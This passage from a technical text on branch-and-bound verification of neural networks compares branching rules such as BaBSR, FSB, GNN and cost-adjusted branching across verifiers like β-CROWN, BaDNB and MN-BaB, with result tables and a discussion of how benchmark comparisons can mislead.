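| Linear programs, 6 CPU cores | 7,014 | 1,352 s | 25% | 193 ms |
| Iterative solver, GPU | 166,478 | 809 s | 20% | 4.9 ms |
| Single backward passes, GPU | 725,628 | 2,418 s | 66% | 3.3 ms |

A 5-millisecond decision would add little to the total time with the linear programs, but with the iterative solver it would take as long as the bounding. In the table, the iterative solver has the lowest mean time even though it ranks in the middle for both tree size and bounding speed, so neither the smallest tree nor the fastest bound guarantees the fastest proof.

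### Four branching rules with the same bounds

De Palma and colleagues then kept the iterative solver and changed only the branching rule. They used 100 requirements for each of the Base, Wide and Deep networks, with a one-hour limit, and counted each timeout as a full hour. They tested BaBSR, the GNN, filtered smart branching (FSB), and FSB's modified score without trial splits.

| Network | Rule | Mean subproblems | Mean time | Timeouts | Time per subproblem |
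|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | BaBSR | 146,700 | 823 s | 20% | 5.6 ms |
| Base | FSB's score, no trials | 125,989 | 704 s | 17% | 5.6 ms |
| Base | GNN | 92,904 | 634 s | 14% | 6.8 ms |
| Base | FSB | 85,434 | 546 s | 12% | 6.4 ms |
| Wide | BaBSR | 67,496 | 524 s | 11% | 7.8 ms |
| Wide | FSB's score, no trials | 38,477 | 300 s | 6% | 7.8 ms |
| Wide | GNN | 25,337 | 275 s | 6% | 10.8 ms |
| Wide | FSB | 20,324 | 247 s | 6% | 12.2 ms |
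| Deep | BaBSR | 15,443 | 234 s | 4% | 15.2 ms |
| Deep | FSB's score, no trials | 13,573 | 256 s | 4% | 18.9 ms |
| Deep | GNN | 3,959 | 88 s | 1% | 22.3 ms |
| Deep | FSB | 1,702 | 32 s | 0% | 19.0 ms |

FSB had the smallest trees and the shortest times on all three networks. Compared with BaBSR, it reduced the number of subproblems by 42% on Base, 70% on Wide and 89% on Deep. Time fell by less, by 34%, 53% and 86%. On Wide, FSB took 57% longer per subproblem than BaBSR, so its tree had to be more than 36% smaller to save time.

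The modified score alone gave smaller trees than BaBSR's score on every network. The trial splits reduced the number of subproblems by another 32% on Base, 47% on Wide and 87% on Deep. Nearly all of FSB's advantage over BaBSR on Deep therefore came from the trials.

On Deep, the modified score produced a tree 12% smaller than BaBSR's, but the proof took 9% longer. According to De Palma and colleagues, all four rules took negligible time to choose splits compared with the time spent on bounding. They explain the extra time per subproblem by noting that the modified score tends to choose ReLUs in earlier layers, so the verifier has to recompute the pre-activation bounds of more later ReLUs. The bounding time tb therefore also depends on the branching rule, which the simple cost model does not include.

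### BaBSR and FSB in β-CROWN

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared BaBSR and FSB on the same three networks, using much faster bounds. Both rules ran inside the same verifier, with 100 requirements per network and a one-hour limit.

| Network | Rule | Mean branches | Mean time | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | BaBSR | 509,609 | 226 s | 6% |
| Base | FSB | 208,018 | 118 s | 3% |
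| Wide | BaBSR | 217,691 | 118 s | 3% |
| Wide | FSB | 116,913 | 78 s | 2% |
| Deep | BaBSR | 205 | 6.12 s | 0% |
| Deep | FSB | 41 | 5.69 s | 0% |

On Base, the average time per branch rose from 0.44 milliseconds with BaBSR to 0.57 with FSB. By the cost model, the tree had to be about 22% smaller to offset the increase, and it was 59% smaller. On Wide, the time per branch rose by a similar proportion and the tree was 46% smaller. Trial splits therefore reduced total time even when the verifier spent less than a millisecond on each branch.

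On Deep, FSB needed only a fifth as many branches but saved just 7% of the time. If each branch takes equally long under both rules, these figures imply about 2.6 milliseconds per branch and 5.6 seconds of other work per requirement. A better branching rule cannot reduce that fixed part, which includes the initial bounds. For easy requirements, the model needs another term:

total time = T0 + N × (tb + td)

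FSB's lower mean time on Base comes almost entirely from solving three more of the 100 requirements than BaBSR. If each timeout counts as an hour, BaBSR's six timeouts account for 216 seconds of its 226-second mean, and FSB's three account for 108 seconds of its 118-second mean. On the requirements it solved, each rule averaged between 10 and 11 seconds.

Trial splits do not always save time. In Li and colleagues' tests on Deep, they made FSB slower than DRG-BaB, although FSB's trees were slightly smaller.

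### How batching changes the cost of a decision

A GPU can process many subproblems at once, and until it is fully occupied, a batch takes little longer than a single subproblem. If a rule needs 20 milliseconds to choose one split and 40 milliseconds to choose splits for a batch of 200 subproblems, batching reduces the time per decision from 20 milliseconds to 0.2.

This saving requires enough open subproblems. A search starts with one, and even if no child closes, it has only 128 after seven rounds of splitting. A tree with 41 branches never fills a large batch, which helps explain why the time per branch was much higher on Deep than on Base in the β-CROWN tests.

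Near the root, there are too few open subproblems to fill the GPU, so the verifier can use the idle capacity for trial splits. With one open subproblem and 15 candidates, it can compute all 30 trial bounds in a single batch. Once open subproblems fill the GPU, trial splits take capacity from ordinary bounding, so each extra pass adds to the total time. This favours rules that do more work on early decisions, such as lookahead, whose overhead was small on hard problems.

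Memory limits the batch size, and the memory a subproblem needs depends on which ReLU is split. In MN-BaB, Ferrari and colleagues keep the pre-activation bounds up to and including the split layer and recompute only those in later layers. A split in a late layer therefore needs less memory, so more subproblems fit in a batch. For network A, one of their two residual networks with six ReLU layers, the batch sizes range from 4 to 100, depending on which layer is split.

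### Cost-adjusted branching

Ferrari and colleagues include these differences in the branching rule itself. Their cost-adjusted branching works with any score that estimates the gain from a split:

adjusted score = score / cost of the split

The cost is the approximate number of arithmetic operations needed to recompute the pre-activation bounds. For a ReLU in layer k, it is

cost = sum over later layers i of 2·d(i)·C(i)

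where d(i) is the number of neurons in layer i and C(i) is the number of operations in one backward pass from that layer to the input. The factor of 2 is there because each neuron needs a lower and an upper bound. A pass through a fully connected layer takes as many operations as the layer has weights. For a convolutional layer, the number is the layer's neurons times the square of the kernel width. A ReLU layer adds one operation per neuron and one per joint constraint.

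For example, take a fully connected network with 100 inputs, three hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output. The weight matrix into each hidden layer has 10,000 entries. Ignoring the small amount of computation in the ReLU layers, a backward pass takes about 10,000 operations from the second hidden layer, 20,000 from the third and 30,000 from the output.

| Layer of the split | Operations |
|---|---|
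| First hidden layer | 2·100·10,000 + 2·100·20,000 + 2·30,000 = 6,060,000 |
| Second hidden layer | 2·100·20,000 + 2·30,000 = 4,060,000 |
| Third hidden layer | 2·30,000 = 60,000 |

A ReLU in the first layer would need a score about 100 times as high as one in the third to be chosen over it. This very strong preference for late layers can be a mistake, because the size of a tree grows exponentially with its depth. Suppose the lower bound has to rise by 1. Splits of type A raise it by 0.25 in both children and take 4 units of work per child, while splits of type B raise it by 0.125 and take 1 unit per child. B has twice the gain per unit of work, but A needs only four levels of splits, with 30 children and 120 units of work, while B needs eight levels, with 510 children and 510 units.

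The adjustment works better near the end of a branch. If the bound has to rise by only 0.1, either split closes both children, and B takes 2 units of work instead of 8. About half of all splits in a balanced tree are on its last level, so a rule that saves time there can save a lot overall.

Ferrari and colleagues recognise that a split's full cost includes its effect on all later steps, but they consider the immediate cost a good enough approximation. Their ablation supports this on the two networks they tested. The table gives results for 100 images per network, with and without the adjustment.

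| Network | Score | Joint constraints | Proved, plain | Proved, adjusted | Time, plain | Time, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | BaBSR | no | 42% | 46% | 247.1 s | 219.3 s |
| A | BaBSR | yes | 47% | 48% | 212.8 s | 202.7 s |
| A | Active constraint score | yes | 51% | 55% | 186.4 s | 170.7 s |
| B | BaBSR | no | 61% | 63% | 78.3 s | 64.9 s |
| B | BaBSR | yes | 63% | 65% | 65.5 s | 51.1 s |
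| B | Active constraint score | yes | 65% | 67% | 52.0 s | 37.8 s |

With the adjustment, the verifier verified more images in less time in all six comparisons. When combined with the active constraint score, the adjustment was faster on every requirement that Ferrari and colleagues compared, with an average speedup of about 50%. They do not report its effect on tree size, so it is unclear how many extra subproblems it created while making bounds faster to compute.

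### Saving time on the bounds instead

BaDNB, De Palma and colleagues' verifier, avoids unequal costs by computing pre-activation bounds only once, before the first split. A split in an early layer then needs no more bounding work than one in a late layer, but the child subproblems have looser bounds. The table shows the effect with FSB as the branching rule in every run.

| Network | Subproblems, recomputed | Subproblems, root only | Time, recomputed | Time, root only |
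|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 56,824 | 97,219 | 385 s | 329 s |
| Wide | 15,750 | 43,953 | 248 s | 230 s |
| Deep | 490 | 534 | 18.0 s | 11.4 s |

Skipping the updates made the tree 71% larger on Base and nearly three times as large on Wide, but it reduced proof time on all three networks. On Base, it halved the time per subproblem from 6.8 to 3.4 milliseconds. When subproblems are faster, a fixed time for choosing each split takes up a larger share of the total, so a slow branching rule has to shrink the tree more to save time overall.

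Deep in the tree, splits tend to bring smaller gains, and more work on each bound can be a better use of time. BaDNB therefore tracks a moving average of the recent gains from splitting. It switches to a more thorough bounding setting if

average gain < (improvement from the thorough setting) × (time of current setting / time of thorough setting)

Suppose recent splits have raised the bound by 0.02 on average, and a setting that takes twice as long raises a test bound by 0.05. Halving 0.05 to account for the extra time gives 0.025, which is more than 0.02, so the verifier switches to the slower setting. On Wide, this rule reduced the average number of subproblems from 43,953 to 11,259 and the time from 230 to 166 seconds.

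### A tighter bound can change the best split

The gain from a split depends on the bounding method, so a rule that predicts gains well for one method can fail with another. To see this, add a third ReLU to the running example, with its own inputs y1 and y2 in [−1, 1]:

g = ReLU(y1 + y2)

f = 2.2 − h1 − 0.5·h2 + g − 0.5(y1 + y2)

The added part equals half the absolute value of y1 + y2, so it is never negative, and the true minimum of f is still 0.2. A smaller g lowers f, so the backward pass replaces g with a line below it. CROWN uses the line y1 + y2 here, which turns the added part into 0.5(y1 + y2), with a minimum of −1. A method that optimises the slope would set it to 0.5, and the added part would then contribute no error.

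The table gives the gains with each method. "Split constraint" means that the bound uses the constraint y1 + y2 ≥ 0 in the active child and y1 + y2 ≤ 0 in the inactive one.

| Bounding method | Bound before the split | Gain in each child of h2 | Gain in each child of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN, split constraint ignored | −1.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| CROWN, split constraint enforced | −1.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Optimised slopes, split constraint enforced | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |

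The best first split is h2 with the weakest bounding method, g with the next weakest, and h2 again with the tightest. β-CROWN enforces split constraints and optimises slopes, so testing a split with a simpler bound can be a misleading guide to how well that split will work with β-CROWN.

MN-BaB may be a practical example. With joint constraints, FSB verified two fewer images than BaBSR on network A and one more on network B, although it had been far ahead in De Palma and colleagues' tests. These differences are too small to show that BaBSR is the better rule in this setting, but FSB's trials clearly lost most of their usual advantage. Ferrari and colleagues point out that both rules estimate gains for a plain backward pass and ignore the joint constraints.

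### How comparisons can mislead

Averaging times over only the solved requirements can change a ranking. In the test on Base with four rules, FSB had the lowest mean time when each timeout counted as an hour. Without the timeouts, the averages are about 111 seconds for the modified score, 128 for BaBSR, 130 for FSB and 151 for the GNN. FSB drops from first to third because it solved eight more hard requirements than BaBSR, and these raise its average.

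Counting timeouts as an hour avoids this problem but makes the result depend on the time limit. The limit also affects tree sizes, because the count for a search that times out includes only the subproblems processed before the limit. If the searches that timed out on Base ran at BaBSR's average speed, each processed about 640,000 subproblems, and these 20 searches account for most of the reported mean of 146,700. A slower rule processes fewer subproblems in an hour, so its unfinished trees look smaller. Comparing tree sizes only on requirements that every rule solved avoids this, but leaves out the hardest cases.

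De Palma and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used requirements from a set that Lu and Kumar selected using BaBSR. This selection may make BaBSR look worse than it is, but De Palma and colleagues consider it an advantage because it removes requirements that are trivial for every verifier or too hard for all of them. The two studies also used the same three networks, all trained with the same method, so they are less independent than they seem.

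α,β-CROWN settles some requirements before it uses the branching rule, because it first searches for a counterexample with an adversarial attack and then tries to prove the requirement without splitting. In Davis and colleagues' tests of lookahead, α,β-CROWN with FSB solved 617 requirements, but only 411 of them were true requirements that needed branch and bound. On the CNN-A-Mix network, lookahead saved an average of 4.0 seconds on requirements of that kind, compared with 1.6 seconds across all solved requirements.

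Comparisons between whole verifiers are even weaker evidence about branching. On all three networks in the β-CROWN paper, β-CROWN with BaBSR was faster than BaDNB with FSB, taking 226 seconds against 309 on Base, even though FSB was always faster than BaBSR within β-CROWN. The difference between the verifiers must come from other factors, such as the bounding method and the hardware.

Time limits can also differ. De Palma and colleagues gave their own verifier an hour per requirement but included competition results for VeriNet, a verifier that had only five minutes. They counted each of VeriNet's timeouts as an hour. On a network with 16,643 ReLUs, these timeouts account for 834 seconds of VeriNet's 846-second average, although VeriNet might have settled some of those requirements in a few more minutes.

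### What current verifiers use

α,β-CROWN uses k-FSB with a small k by default, according to Akinwande and colleagues. Davis and colleagues describe FSB as the standard heuristic in recent work. In Marabou, they name pseudo-impact as the state of the art, although in Swisa and Katz's tests on aircraft controllers it solved far fewer problems than polarity or BaBSR.

Counting backward passes shows why α,β-CROWN keeps the shortlist short. Suppose bounding two children takes 100 backward passes, BaBSR's score takes one, and each candidate on the shortlist adds two. A split without trials then takes 101 passes. The table shows how much smaller the tree must be for k-FSB to match BaBSR's total running time if the passes run one after another.

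| Shortlist length k | Passes per split | Reduction in tree size needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 107 | 6% |
| 10 | 121 | 17% |
| 100 | 301 | 66% |
| 200 | 501 | 80% |

A GPU with spare capacity can run many of these passes in parallel, which lowers the thresholds. When few subproblems are open, GenBaB's limit of 200 candidates for the power-plant benchmark is therefore less extreme than it looks.
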